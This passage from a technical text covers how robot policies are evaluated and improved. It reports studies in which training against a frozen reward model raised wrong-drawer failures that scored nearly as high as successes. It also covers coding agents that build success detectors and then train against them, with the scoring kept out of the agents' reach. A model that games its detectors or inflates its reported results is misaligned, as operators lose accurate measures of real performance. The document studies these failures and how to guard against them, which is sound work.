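The candidate could, by chance, fail in ways that the detector scores as success. Training makes these failures more likely because it favours whatever the detector scores highly. Many robots now train against reward models, which are detectors that give a graded score instead of a yes or no.

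*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu et al., 2026) tested such training with a frozen reward model that nobody tampered with. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward model, Robometer, gave nearly the same score when the robot opened the upper drawer instead. After training against Robometer, success rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, and wrong-drawer failures rose by 10.9 points from 14.1%. Training on the simulator's record of the true outcome raised success by 13.9 points, with no clear change in wrong-drawer failures.

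The effect carried over to hardware. Luo and colleagues ran the simulation-trained policies on a real Franka arm, with 120 trials for each training method. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% for the starting policy to 24.2% after Robometer training, but the true success rate also rose, from 10.8% to 17.5%, so a team tracking only that rate would have seen an improvement.

Robometer had also passed the usual accuracy check. It scored the success higher in 85% of comparisons between a success and a failure from the starting policy. But most of those failures achieved little, which made them easy to score low. Robometer scored the success higher in only 54% of comparisons with wrong-drawer failures, which is close to chance.

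#### Why both outcomes grow

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard model of training that rewards high scores but penalises moving far from the starting policy. If $\pi_0(\tau)$ is the starting policy's probability of producing a trial $\tau$, and $r(\tau)$ is the trial's score, the best policy under this penalty is

$$\pi_\beta(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

A smaller $\beta$ means a weaker penalty and stronger training. Under weak training, an outcome becomes more common whenever its average score exceeds the average of the trials it can replace, even if success scores higher.

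On the drawer task, the average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures, and 0.32 for all trials, so the remaining failures averaged about 0.18. As a rough illustration, if every trial receives its group's average score and $\beta = 0.5$, the formula raises successes from 17% to 30% of trials and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%. After training, the measured shares were about 27% for successes and 25% for wrong-drawer failures.

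#### A check before training

The rule needs only trials from the starting policy, so a team can apply it before training begins:

1. Run the starting policy on the test set, for 120 to 512 trials in these studies.
2. Have a person or simulator label each trial a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every trial with the reward model.
4. Reject the reward model if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the trials they could replace.

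The prediction held in all nine studies, and in seven of them Luo and colleagues made it before training. In one, a simulated stacking task, the check flagged one of three object placements. Training then raised wrong-object stacks from 20% to 69% in that placement and eliminated them in the other two. Labelling a few hundred trials takes far less work than labelling the 5,040 in a full training run, but someone has to think of the failure types first. For the packing arm, these types might include wrong items, items on the rim and crushed contents.

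Robometer's published training method also includes a yes-or-no success test. On simulated drawer trials, the test passed 73% of real successes ($s$) and 89% of wrong-drawer failures ($f$). For that kind of failure, $s - f$ is negative, so recorded successes could rise while real ones fall.

Other reward models have similar weaknesses. *SOLE-R1* (2026) reports that general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, when used as rewards, fail mainly because robots learn behaviour that raises the predicted progress without completing the task. In a nut-assembly example from *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), the predicted reward rose throughout training even though the robot never assembled the nut.

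A reward model's overall accuracy still matters. In simulation, *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of 0.83 between that accuracy and the success of policies trained on the model. It also tested 22 vision-language models on 2,831 real-robot episodes, and none did well across all tasks. The paper's own 8-billion-parameter model improved training on a real robot more than a Gemini robotics model did, but less than human rewards. *CriticHack* adds that a good average can hide one kind of failure that training will make more frequent, and it found this effect with the *RoboReward* model too.

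### ENPIRE: agents that build the detector and then train against it

*ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) automated almost the whole loop on real hardware. Its fleet has eight stations, each with two robot arms, cameras, a computer and a coding agent (a language model that writes and runs programs). The tasks include pushing a T-shaped block into place, inserting pins into 4 mm holes, seating a graphics card and cutting a zip tie.

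In the first stage, the agents build the test equipment with some human help. People record a few minutes of successes and failures and specify how accurate and fast the detector must be. An agent writes the detector and tests it on labelled examples that the agent may study but not train on. The agent cannot change how the system computes the score.

For the zip tie, the agent used SAM3, a segmentation model that outlines objects named in text. The detector crops images from a top camera and a side camera, outlines the strap and the head of the tie, and checks in each view whether the strap passes through the head. It combines the two results to keep one misleading view from producing a false success, and it returns a result within 150 milliseconds. If each view wrongly scored 20% of failures as successes and the errors were independent, requiring both views to show success would cut $f$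 to 4%. If the same glare or the same finger blocking the tie caused the errors in both views, $f$ could stay at 20%.

The pin detector combines the pin's alignment in the image, the insertion depth computed from the arm's joints, and the torque at the end of the arm. For the T-shaped block, a command moves the arm out of the top camera's view before the check and returns it afterward.

The agents also write the reset programs. These locate the objects, plan a collision-free path, grip with limited force, use gripper torque to detect slips, and retry when a step fails. For tasks that depend on contact, the reset takes the robot straight to the hardest phase, such as holding a pin above its hole. This saves robot time, but the resulting success rate covers only the insertion, not the pickup before it.

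The detector and reset programs then stay fixed. In the second stage, the agents read papers, propose ideas, edit the training code, run the robots and keep changes that raise the success rate. They choose between methods such as imitating demonstrations and reinforcement learning, and copy useful changes from one another through Git, a version-control system.

Xiao and colleagues report that eight stations working together took about 40 minutes to reach a near-perfect success rate on pin insertion, while one station took more than an hour and a half. On the T-shaped block, eight stations took about two hours and one took about five. All three coding agents solved the block task in simulation with hand-written control rules, but two of them failed on real robots. In larger fleets, each robot was idle for more of the time, and language-model computation grew faster than the number of robots.

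NVIDIA's *ENPIRE* project page shows which ideas raised the team's average on pin insertion. A training term that keeps the policy close to the demonstrations added 10.8 points, and mixing demonstrations into reinforcement learning added 3.8. One chart also shows a 12.5-point gain for a step labelled "Re-evaluate". If that step only repeated the measurement, as its name suggests, the largest labelled gain came from scoring again, not from a better policy.

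#### What 99% means

The project page reports a headline result of 99% "pass@8". In software testing, pass@8 usually means that at least one of eight independent attempts succeeds. The paper instead defines success as completing the task within one rollout that allows eight retries, each of which can draw on earlier failures. Xiao and colleagues chose this measure because it rewards recovery as well as precision.

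The success rate of a single try is hard to infer from this figure. Eight independent tries with a 44% chance of success each would also give a 99% chance of at least one success, since $1 - 0.56^8 = 0.99$. ENPIRE's tries are not independent, so its single-try rate could be higher or lower than 44%. Retrying suits a pin that the robot can pull out and insert again, but it suits the packing arm less well because a first miss can crush the item or drop it on the floor.

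Retries also give the detector more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a robot succeeds on 44% of tries and stops as soon as its detector reports success. If the detector passes every real success and 5% of failures, about 6% of the reported completions are false. ENPIRE's main results do not include $s$ and $f$ for its detectors, so the effect of such errors on the 99% figure is unknown.

### Remedies and what they cost

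How well a detector finds false successes can depend on which sensor data it uses. In *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, Bedi (2026) simulated two tasks and tested whether a second detector could find the false successes among episodes the robot had recorded as successes. When a robot passed a cube from one arm to the other, the detector found 97% of the false successes using joint readings and 99% using camera images. For peg insertion, it found 65% using joint readings and 94% using images. Adding force data made no measurable difference in either task. Bedi treats the joint-reading results as upper bounds because they rely on velocity differences so small that noise in a real sensor would hide them.

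An extra force sensor is worth buying only if the failure changes the force it measures. On the packing arm, finger torque can reveal a slip but not a wrong item of similar size and weight to the right one. A barcode reader would be better for catching wrong items. Each new sensor also needs calibration.

Software changes to a general-purpose detector have brought smaller gains. Navasardyan and colleagues had a model find the part of the image that shows the outcome and crop to it, which raised the best detector's balanced accuracy by 2.3 points. The crop corrected 223 labels but made 160 correct ones wrong. A majority vote of the three best detectors scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best one alone, at about three times the cost. On contact-rich assembly, the vote scored only 0.55.

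Freezing the detector outside the improvement loop stops the agent from lowering a threshold or rewriting the scoring code, but the *CriticHack* results show that a policy can still learn to exploit a frozen detector. Engineers will also have to recalibrate the detector when a camera moves or the packaging changes. They should do this outside the loop, then rescore stored recordings of the incumbent with the new detector, so that a change in scoring isn't mistaken for a change in the arm's performance. Setup can be quick. In *AutoEval*, a new test station took one to three hours of human work and under five hours in total.

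**People can audit a random sample of picks.** The sample has to include picks that the detector passed, because the false successes are among them. Suppose staff inspect 200 random picks by the candidate. They should find about 30 failures, of which the detector passed about 18. If the detector's error rate were the same as for the incumbent, it would have passed about six, so even this small audit would expose the problem. At 30 seconds a pick, the audit would take an hour and 40 minutes.

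The audit also estimates the success rate directly, to within about five points either way at 95% confidence. Using 200 human labels to measure $s$ and $f$ for the correction formula can be less efficient. With 100 known successes and 100 known failures, the candidate's corrected rate has a margin of about 11 points either way under the variance formula from Lee, Zeng and colleagues, even with unlimited detector labels, because $s - f$ is only 0.35. Finding 100 failures would also require inspecting about 670 picks.

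Fiedler had better results with a method called PPI++, which starts from the audited rate and uses the detector only for a small adjustment:

$$\hat\theta = \bar{y} + \lambda\,(o_{\text{all}} - o_{\text{audit}})$$

Here $\bar{y}$ is the success rate found by the auditors, and the two $o$ terms are the success rates reported by the detector on all picks and on the audited ones. The weight $\lambda$ shrinks as the detector gets worse. If the auditors find 84% success, and the detector reports 89% on the audited picks and 89.75% on all picks, a weight of 0.49 gives an estimate of 84.4%. For this candidate, the adjustment improves the estimate about as much as auditing 40 more picks would. For the incumbent, whose failures the detector catches more often, it helps about as much as auditing 170 more. In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ identified the better model but overstated its lead as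 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8.

Auditors who watch the same overhead video as the detector will miss the same hidden failures. At least some of them need to open the cartons, check that each item is the right one and undamaged, and record which version packed it. Crushed contents would then count against the candidate before customers report them. Even with perfect labels, outcomes vary by chance, so the gate also needs enough audited trials to distinguish two versions that perform similarly.

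## Judging whether a new version is better from few trials

A policy that succeeds on 90% of picks may succeed on 86 of one set of 100 picks and 94 of the next. The number of trials needed to tell a better candidate from a lucky one depends mostly on how small a difference the operators want to detect.

### How many trials a comparison needs

Statisticians fix two error rates before a comparison. The significance level, usually 5%, is the chance of declaring a difference between two equally good versions. The power, usually 80%, is the chance of detecting a real difference of a stated size. If the incumbent succeeds at rate $p_0$ and the candidate at $p_1$, each version needs about

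$$n \approx (1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)}{(p_1 - p_0)^2}$$

trials, where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal curve for those two error rates. For 92% and 97%, the numerator is 0.1027 and the denominator 0.0025, which gives about 320 trials per version. Because the gap is squared, halving it roughly quadruples the number.

| Success rates | Example | Trials per version |
|---|---|---|
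| 79.2% and 98.3% | Phone packaging before and after practice by the 96-robot fleet | 40 |
| 92% and 97% | Freezer restocking before and after live practice | 320 |
| 90% and 95% | A large improvement in the packing arm | 430 |
| 90% and 85% | A bad regression in the packing arm | 680 |
| 90% and 92% | A typical nightly improvement in the packing arm | 3,200 |

The packing fleet makes 1,600 picks an hour, so it could supply 3,200 trials of each version in four hours. A person would need 53 hours to inspect all 6,400 at 30 seconds each. The success detector is faster, but its errors usually shrink the measured difference between the versions, which raises the number of trials required in the table.

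Most robotics evaluations are much smaller. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual number at 10 to 60 trials per setting. With 50 trials, a measured success rate of 90% has a margin of error of about eight points either way.

A five-point gain can be weak evidence that a new version is better. *Learning while Deploying* gives freezer scores that rise from 92% to 97% but does not report how many trials it used for each score. The smallest number that fits all its freezer scores is 36 per version. With 36 trials each, the older version would have failed three times and the newer one once. If those four failures had fallen at random between two equally good versions, the newer one would have had at most one of them 31% of the time.

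Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Find Something You Can't Do*, report a larger gain, measured over more trials. Their system, FIND, lets a real Franka arm practise eight tabletop tasks without a person resetting the scene after every attempt. The tasks come in reversible pairs, such as opening and closing a drawer, so one attempt can leave the scene ready for another. A vision-language model identifies which tasks the current scene allows, and the system favours those with low recent success rates. The pretrained policy stays frozen while a small second network learns corrections to its motions.

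The arm's average success rate, as scored by people, rose from 55% to 71.9%. The final versions from five separate training runs each made 20 trials of each task, for a total of 800 trials. Fang and colleagues give no margin of error for the 71.9%, but even if the starting figure rests on only 160 trials, chance in the trials would move the difference by about eight points either way, about half the size of the gain. The experiment is therefore good evidence that this kind of practice helps on average. For a single task in a single run, however, 20 trials leave a margin of about 20 points, which is too wide to judge reliably whether that run improved that skill.

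A few trials are enough to detect a very large gain. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a real two-armed robot's success at stacking cups rose from 40% to 90% over five rounds of practice, with 20 attempts in each round. If the evaluation also used 20 trials per version, two equally good versions would produce such a rise by chance about once in 900 comparisons. Early rounds often bring jumps of this size. Operators of a mature packing arm that improves by a percentage point or two at a time will need many more trials to tell whether a new version is better.

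### Stopping when the result looks good

Suppose the packing arm's operators test both versions on 100 picks, find no significant difference, and run another 100. They continue until the candidate is significantly ahead or the shift ends. An ordinary test allows a 5% chance of error for one look at the data, and each further look gives the operators another chance to mistake a lucky streak for a real improvement.

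In *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop*, Yu (2026) simulated results for two equally good policies and applied an ordinary paired test after every 100 episodes, up to 1,200. This repeated testing wrongly promoted the candidate in 16.1% of runs.

Operators can limit the chance of a false result by fixing the number of trials in advance and testing only once. But this wastes robot time when one version is obviously worse, and when the result is close, they can't add trials and test again without raising that chance. A sequential test lets them check the results repeatedly while keeping the total chance of a false result below the chosen limit.

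#### STEP

Snyder, Hancock and colleagues call their method STEP. Before testing starts, the operators choose the maximum number of trials per version and a limit on the chance of a false result. STEP divides this limit evenly over the trials. With a maximum of 500 trials and a limit of 5%, each trial may add 0.01 percentage points to the chance of a false result.

After $n$ trials of each version, only two counts matter, the incumbent's successes and the candidate's. For a range of success rates, a program calculates how often two equally good versions would produce each pair of counts. It then marks as many pairs as it can as "stop, the candidate is better" without exceeding the error allowed so far at any of those rates. It marks pairs as "stop, the incumbent is better" in the same way. Operators use the resulting lookup tables, computed in advance, to decide after each trial whether to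 stop or continue.

Snyder and colleagues applied STEP to recorded trials of a two-armed robot folding a towel. One policy had succeeded in 56% of 50 trials and a version trained for longer in 92%. STEP would have needed 19 to 23 trials of each to reach a decision, depending on the maximum number of trials set beforehand. In a simulated comparison over three tasks, STEP needed 392 trials per policy, while two earlier sequential methods needed 554 and 578, and fixed batches would have used 1,500.

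The savings in trials disappear when the two versions perform similarly. In 100 real trials each, one policy placed a carrot on a plate 68% of the time and another did so 76% of the time. Neither STEP nor the other methods could establish which policy was better. Snyder and colleagues estimate that a confident decision would take about 500 trials per policy if those were the true rates.

#### N-SCORE

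STEP accepts only success or failure. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, describe N-SCORE, which also accepts partial credit, such as three of four steps completed. It keeps a running measure of evidence, $X$, that starts at 1. After each pair of trials, with scores $r_0$ for the incumbent and $r_1$ for the candidate on a scale from 0 to 1, it updates

$$X_{n+1} = X_n\,\bigl(1 + \xi\,(r_1 - r_0)\bigr)$$

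and declares the candidate better once $X$ reaches $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the error limit. For a limit of 5%, the threshold is 20. The number $\xi$, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly one pair can move the evidence. The method adjusts it from earlier results, but always before seeing the next pair.

With $\xi = 0.5$, a pair in which only the candidate succeeds multiplies $X$ by 1.5, a pair in which only the incumbent succeeds halves it, and a tie leaves it unchanged. Eight wins without a loss bring $X$ to 25.6, past the threshold of 20. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, $X$ does not grow on average, and Ville's inequality limits the chance that it ever reaches 20 to one in 20. This limit holds no matter how often the operators check $X$ or how long they continue testing.

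If the candidate succeeds in 97% of trials and the incumbent in 92%, $X$ grows by only about 1.2% per pair, so a decision takes roughly 250 pairs on average. Sequential testing saves the most trials when the difference is large.

Snyder and colleagues replayed existing evaluation data for two policies on five simulated and five real tasks. The table gives the total number of trials each method would have used. If a method reached no decision on a task, they counted the full batch.

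| Data | Fixed batches | STEP, success or failure | N-SCORE, success or failure | N-SCORE, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 2,000 | 1,280 | 1,488 | 598 |
| Hardware | 500 | 376 | 388 | 286 |

STEP is the faster choice when trials are scored only as success or failure. N-SCORE's advantage comes from richer scores, which measure partial progress as well as completion. For example, a packing arm can earn more partial credit by getting items to the carton's rim more often, without packing more cartons. Operators who use partial credit to run fewer trials should still check completed picks before release.

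### Choosing the best of many candidates

An automated improver can easily produce 20 candidates. Suppose each has the same 90% success rate as the incumbent and gets 50 trials. The best score will average about 97%, and about half the time the winner will have 49 or 50 successes. Choosing the highest score causes this overestimate, even if nobody stops a test early or checks the results more than once.

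Yu ran into this problem in a simulated campaign. An agent spent 27 rounds trying to improve SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, from a reported 55% success rate to more than 70% on ten tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. Each evaluation used 100 episodes. A version from the second round scored 63% and became the incumbent, and no later version beat it. When Yu evaluated that version repeatedly, for 1,200 episodes in total, its success rate was 56.5%. According to Yu, the best of 27 such scores is on average 9.8 percentage points too high.

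The lucky score also distorts later decisions, because new candidates must beat it. A version with a true rate of 60% would have been an improvement in that campaign, but it would usually have scored below the recorded 63%.

The simplest remedy is to use the first scores only to pick a finalist, then test the finalist and the incumbent on fresh trials. If the 20 candidates are equally good, the finalist's expected score in the new trials returns to 90%. For the packing arm, screening would take 1,000 picks, and retesting both versions with enough trials to detect a rise from 90% to 95% would take about 860 more. Another option is to test every candidate to a stricter standard with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% error limit equally among the 20 comparisons. This raises the number of trials per version from 430 to about 820, or some 17,000 picks for all 21 versions. Screening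 first takes far fewer picks, but with only 50 trials per candidate it may miss the best one.

*AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for ranking several versions. It runs an N-SCORE test on each pair and gives each pair a share of the overall error limit. When it settles a pair, it passes that pair's share to the undecided pairs, which makes them easier to settle. It chooses the next version to try partly at random, favouring versions in undecided pairs with large shares. Operators can stop at any time and take a partial ranking, and the chance that it contains any wrong ordering stays within the limit.

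A simulator or an expert's guess can guide the initial shares. A poor guess increases the number of trials needed but does not weaken the guarantee, and even a good guess may save few trials. In a towel-folding comparison, a video model whose predictions had a 0.89 correlation with the real results reduced the number of trials only from 204 to 195.

On recorded hardware trials of four policies, AnyRank needed about half as many trials as the Bonferroni correction. With seven policies, it left the top five unranked after 5,106 trials because their average scores ranged only from 0.40 to 0.46. A public leaderboard's method ranked all seven from the same data, but its ranking had changed since 2,450 trials. Badithela and colleagues also tested 20 policies on artificial data, with at most 500 trials of each. AnyRank settled 182 of the 190 pairs in 9,075 trials, while the Bonferroni correction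 settled 175 in 9,220.

The packing arm's gate usually only has to identify which candidates beat the incumbent, without fully ranking them. With 20 candidates, this takes 20 comparisons instead of comparing all 210 possible pairs among the 21 versions.

### Testing the versions on different days

Suppose the operators have a month of results for the incumbent and test the candidate on Tuesday. During that month most bags were matt, and either version would have succeeded on 92% of picks. On Tuesday the supplier sends glossy bags, and either version would succeed on 87%, so the candidate appears five points worse. More trials make this mistake more likely. With about 590 picks of each version, an ordinary statistical test would show the false difference four times in five.

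Sequential tests such as STEP, N-SCORE and AnyRank have the same weakness, because they assume that trials are independent and that both versions face the same mix of conditions. Yu simulated trials in which the test conditions gave each version its own lasting advantage or disadvantage. The sequential tests' false-promotion rate rose to between 12% and 50%, depending on how the conditions varied, compared with about 0.3% when both versions shared the same conditions.

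Interleaving the two versions removes most of the bias from changing conditions. Operators run both on the same arms during the same hours, in random order, so that glossy bags, a warm motor or a worn finger pad affect both. If eight arms run only the candidate and eight run only the incumbent, one group may have newer pads, so the groups should swap versions halfway through, or each arm should alternate between them. When the versions take turns on the same bin, one that scatters items makes the next one's task harder, so the bin needs a reset before each trial, or each version needs its own bin.

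Pairing goes further by giving both versions the same starting condition, such as the same pouch in the same place. The comparison then depends only on the pairs in which one version succeeds and the other fails. With success rates of 92% and 97%, results would differ in about 10.5% of pairs if the trials were unrelated. If shared conditions cut that to 7%, because both versions fail on the same difficult items, about 220 pairs provide as much evidence as 320 separate trials per version.

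Pairing can't make outcomes repeat exactly. When Yu reran 100 simulated episodes with the same policy and starting states, 22 of them changed outcome, although the total number of successes stayed the same. Real trials will vary more. If a trial passed before an update and fails after it, the engineer therefore has to repeat it with both versions before calling the failure a regression.

### A gate worked through

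Yu's system, AgenticRobotics, uses several of these ideas in its gate. A language-model agent trains and evaluates robot policies without a person present. Yu tested the system only in simulation.

Suppose the incumbent succeeds in 85 of 100 trials and the candidate in 93. The gate first adds one success and one failure to each count, a correction that makes small samples behave better. The adjusted rates are

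$$\tilde p_0 = \frac{86}{102} = 0.843, \qquad \tilde p_1 = \frac{94}{102} = 0.922$$

The margin of error for the difference, written $w$, is then

$$w = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.843 \times 0.157}{102} + \frac{0.922 \times 0.078}{102}} \approx 0.088$$

The gate promotes a candidate outright only if it leads by at least $1.5w$, which is 13.2 points here. This candidate leads by eight points, so it goes to confirmation. It would have needed about 98 successes to pass outright against the incumbent's 85.

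Confirmation uses paired trials. Suppose 100 new pairs again give 85 successes for the incumbent and 93 for the candidate. If only the candidate succeeded in ten pairs and only the incumbent in two, the candidate passes at the 5% level, because equally good versions would produce a split at least this uneven, in either direction, 3.9% of the time. If the counts were 12 and four, the candidate would still lead by eight points, but that probability would be 7.7% and the incumbent would stay.

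The strict first step has a drawback. In Yu's simulated comparisons, the $1.5w$ rule promoted an equally good candidate in only 0.2% of cases. A simpler rule that requires a fixed 12-point lead did so in 4.9% of cases, and it detected a true eight-point improvement only 31% of the time. One sequential test detected the same improvement 86% of the time, after 700 episodes on average, with a false-promotion rate of 0.7%. The $1.5w$ rule was chosen partly because the agent can compute it from four numbers without storing a history.

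#### When the last version was the best

Yu then tested whether gates lead to better policies, evaluating eight successive versions from one training run in 200 simulated episodes each. Yu used five of the ten tasks to choose a version and the other five to judge the choice. The table shows the success rate on the judging tasks for each selection method and, for methods with a gate, the average number of false promotions per run.

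| Way of choosing | Success on the judging tasks | False promotions per run |
|---|---|---|
| Take the final version | 60.0% | no gate |
| Take the version with the best score | 54.0% | no gate |
| Gate with a sequential test | 53.9% | 0.067 |
| Gate with an 8-point margin | 51.8% | 0.005 |
| Gate with a 12-point margin | 50.0% | 0.001 |

Taking the final version, which needs no testing, beat every choice based on measurement by 5.6 to 10.0 points. The 12-point gate produced the fewest false promotions but the worst final policy. In a separate replay, the 8-point margin produced at most 0.021 false promotions per run.

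One reason for this result is that the tasks used to choose a version favoured different versions than the tasks used to judge it, so scoring the first set more precisely would not have helped much. The other is that the training run kept improving to the end, which is the easiest case for a rule that always takes the newest version. Yu expects the opposite result in a run that gets worse near the end, as the SmolVLA campaign did, but did not test this.

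The experiment shows that gates mainly prevent harm, but it covers a single training run, so it can't show that they aren't worth using. A gate strict enough to stop nearly every false promotion will also reject real improvements, so operators should set its margin by comparing the harm from each kind of error. A strict gate is worth the delay if a bad candidate would crush goods all night, but a more lenient one may be better if the candidate will control one arm under supervision. In both cases, the test items should resemble the items the arm will pack.

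### Better, not worse, and old skills

Some updates aim to save time or money, and their developers claim only that the success rate has not fallen. In *Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation* (2026), a language-model agent learned to hand over to a retrained policy earlier in each task. Across 50 simulated tasks, the cost of language-model calls fell by 41.3% and the time per episode by 37.5%, while the success rate did not drop.

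A test that finds no significant difference doesn't establish that an update does no harm. The carrot experiment found no significant difference between 68% and 76% because 100 trials were too few. If such a result counted as proof of no harm, a harmful update would be more likely to pass with fewer trials.

To show that a candidate is not worse, the operators first state the largest loss they would accept. The candidate passes if the margin of error around the measured difference excludes any larger loss. If both versions of the packing arm truly succeed on 90% of picks, ruling out a loss of five points takes about 565 trials per version, and ruling out two points takes about 3,500. The operators should compare each candidate with a fixed, well-tested older version as well as with the incumbent, because ten nightly updates could each lose a permitted two points and together take the arm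 from 90% to 70%.

An average can also hide the loss of a skill. Han and colleagues list keeping existing capabilities as one of the conditions that determine whether gains accumulate during deployment. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, a comparison method that learned from human corrections raised the average over eight real tasks from 76% to 85%, but its score for brewing tea fell from 64% to 60%. Readers would need the number of trials to tell whether that drop was real.

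Suppose the packing arm handles ten types of item equally often. A candidate gains three points on nine of them but loses 20 points on flat pouches, so its average still rises by 0.7 points. A regression test for old skills would run separate trials for each type. Detecting a fall from 90% to 70% takes about 60 trials per version for one type. With ten types, however, separate tests at the 5% level would raise at least one false alarm in 40% of harmless updates. Dividing the 5% among the ten tests raises the requirement to about 100 trials per type, or 1,000 per version. That is practical for detecting large losses, but detecting a loss of two or three points in every skill before each update would take too many trials. Such small losses will often be found only by monitoring after release.

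FIND includes a light form of this check. When choosing what to practice, it weights each task by one minus the success rate over the last 20 attempts, but never lets the weight fall to zero, so the robot occasionally repeats skills it has mastered. If a skill's true success rate fell from 95% to 80%, the next 20 attempts would still show 90% or better about one time in five. Those attempts could also take many hours to collect because the system rarely selects mastered skills. Fang and colleagues use the repeats to direct practice. An operator who wanted to use them to decide whether to accept a new version would need a fixed number of trials for each old skill.

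### What zero accidents can establish

Success rates come from events that happen often. Accidents are rare, and a test may contain none. If accidents occur independently with probability $p$ per trial, the chance of seeing none in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

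After 300 trials without an accident, the true accident rate could still be about 1%. On the packing fleet, that would mean 16 accidents an hour. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the operators would need 30,000 picks without an accident, or about 19 hours of work by all 16 arms. One accident in those 30,000 picks would raise the upper bound on the rate to about 1.6 in 10,000.

The same arithmetic applies to the table-contact check in Yang and Xu's gate. A candidate with a true contact rate of 4% would have had about a 5% chance of showing no contact in 72 validation attempts. The arithmetic also applies to success detectors. The model that Fang and colleagues chose to judge outcomes was right on all 100 of their test cases, which is compatible with an error rate of up to 3%.

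The bound assumes that someone would have noticed any accident and that the test conditions match those of later work. Three hundred gentle picks from a tidy bin are weak evidence that the arm is safe with an overfull one. An operator can learn more from 300 trials by including the conditions most likely to cause harm, such as fragile items, a crowded bin and a dropped network connection. The result applies to those conditions rather than to an average hour of work. Some of these conditions are too dangerous or costly to try on a real arm.

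## Testing without acting: simulation, recorded data and shadow runs

In a simulator, an overfull bin or a dropped network connection does no damage, and each extra trial takes only computing time. Operators can also estimate a candidate's results from the incumbent's logs without running the candidate on the arms, but only if the incumbent acted with some randomness, which loses a few picks. A shadow run gives the candidate live sensor readings while the incumbent keeps control of the arm. It needs a second computer beside each arm and takes as long as the work it covers.

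### Simulated trials

Dong and colleagues distinguish physics simulators, which store the scene's state explicitly, from world models, which are neural networks that learn from recorded data how a scene changes after each action.

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, describe SIMPLER, a set of physics-simulated scenes based on two common test setups for real robots. To match the motion, they replayed recorded commands in the simulator and adjusted the simulated arm's stiffness and damping until its gripper followed nearly the same path as the real one. To match the images, they put photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects and textured the objects from real pictures. They aimed for a simulator that ranks policies correctly, even if its success rates are wrong, rather than an exact copy, which would also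 have needed the friction and centre of mass of every object.

#### Measuring agreement with hardware

To check a simulator, researchers run several policies both in simulation and on hardware and compare the two sets of success rates. Pearson correlation is 1 when the simulated rates rise in a straight line with the real ones. Spearman correlation uses only the rank order. Li and colleagues added the mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV. When the simulator puts two policies in the wrong order, the violation is the gap between their real success rates, $R_i$ and $R_j$. MMRV takes the largest violation for each of the $N$ policies and averages them:

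$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\; |R_i - R_j|\cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{simulator orders } i, j \text{ wrongly}]$$

Zero is the best score. The table applies the three measures to two imaginary simulators of the packing arm.

| | Real arm | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| Good candidate | 92% | 68% | 60% |
| Bad candidate | 85% | 60% | 68% |
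| Pearson | | 0.89 | −0.58 |
| Spearman | | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| MMRV | | 0.013 | 0.053 |

A gate based on either simulator would reject the good candidate. Simulator A still looks sound on two of the measures because its only mistake involves a gap of two points, but nightly updates usually produce gaps of about that size. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) also warns that Pearson correlation becomes unstable when the policies have similar real success rates.

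Li and colleagues found a strong correlation between SIMPLER and hardware results for several open-source policies, over about 1,500 episodes on two types of robot. Later hardware tests by Zhou and colleagues, whose *AutoEval* stations score real arms automatically, were less favourable. SIMPLER matched reality well on some tasks, such as opening a drawer. But one policy, Open-π0, often succeeded at putting a real eggplant in the sink and did very badly with the simulated one, so a gate that required a high SIMPLER score would have kept it out of service. Zhou and colleagues concluded that SIMPLER's accuracy depends on the policy, since each policy reacts differently to the remaining flaws in the simulation.

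#### World models as simulators

A world model has to learn the effects of a plastic bag's friction from video, but nobody has to program the friction into it. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) introduced the method now called WorldGym. The policy receives a starting image and chooses a few actions, and the world model generates the frames that should follow. The policy then chooses its next actions based on those frames. At the end, a vision-language model assesses from a sample of the frames whether the robot completed the task.

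Quevedo and colleagues compared the resulting success rates with those from LIBERO, a physics simulator, and found that the world model ranked the policies in the same order. But its success rates were too low for actions like those in its training data and too high for unfamiliar ones. Compared with video of real robots, the model reproduced the arm's movements well but simulated object interactions less realistically. A simulated packing arm might therefore grip a pouch in the right place, but the pouch might not then behave like a real one.

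*Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) repeats the WorldGym test with five world models, using three policies and 17 tasks with known real-robot success rates. It calculates the correlation across the 17 tasks for each policy, and across all 51 policy-task combinations. A high correlation for one policy may only mean the model separates easy tasks from hard ones. Operators choosing between an incumbent and a candidate need to know whether the model predicts the difference between two policies on the same tasks.

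World models differ in how reliably they work as evaluators, so the choice of model matters. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) compares seven of them on eight manipulation tasks, in more than 324,000 simulated trials. Their reliability depended on factors including the training data, how the model encodes actions, and its memory of earlier frames. The paper's own model, trained on more than 12,000 hours of data, beat strong alternatives by 14.9% on its main measure of agreement.

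#### Selecting candidates by simulator score

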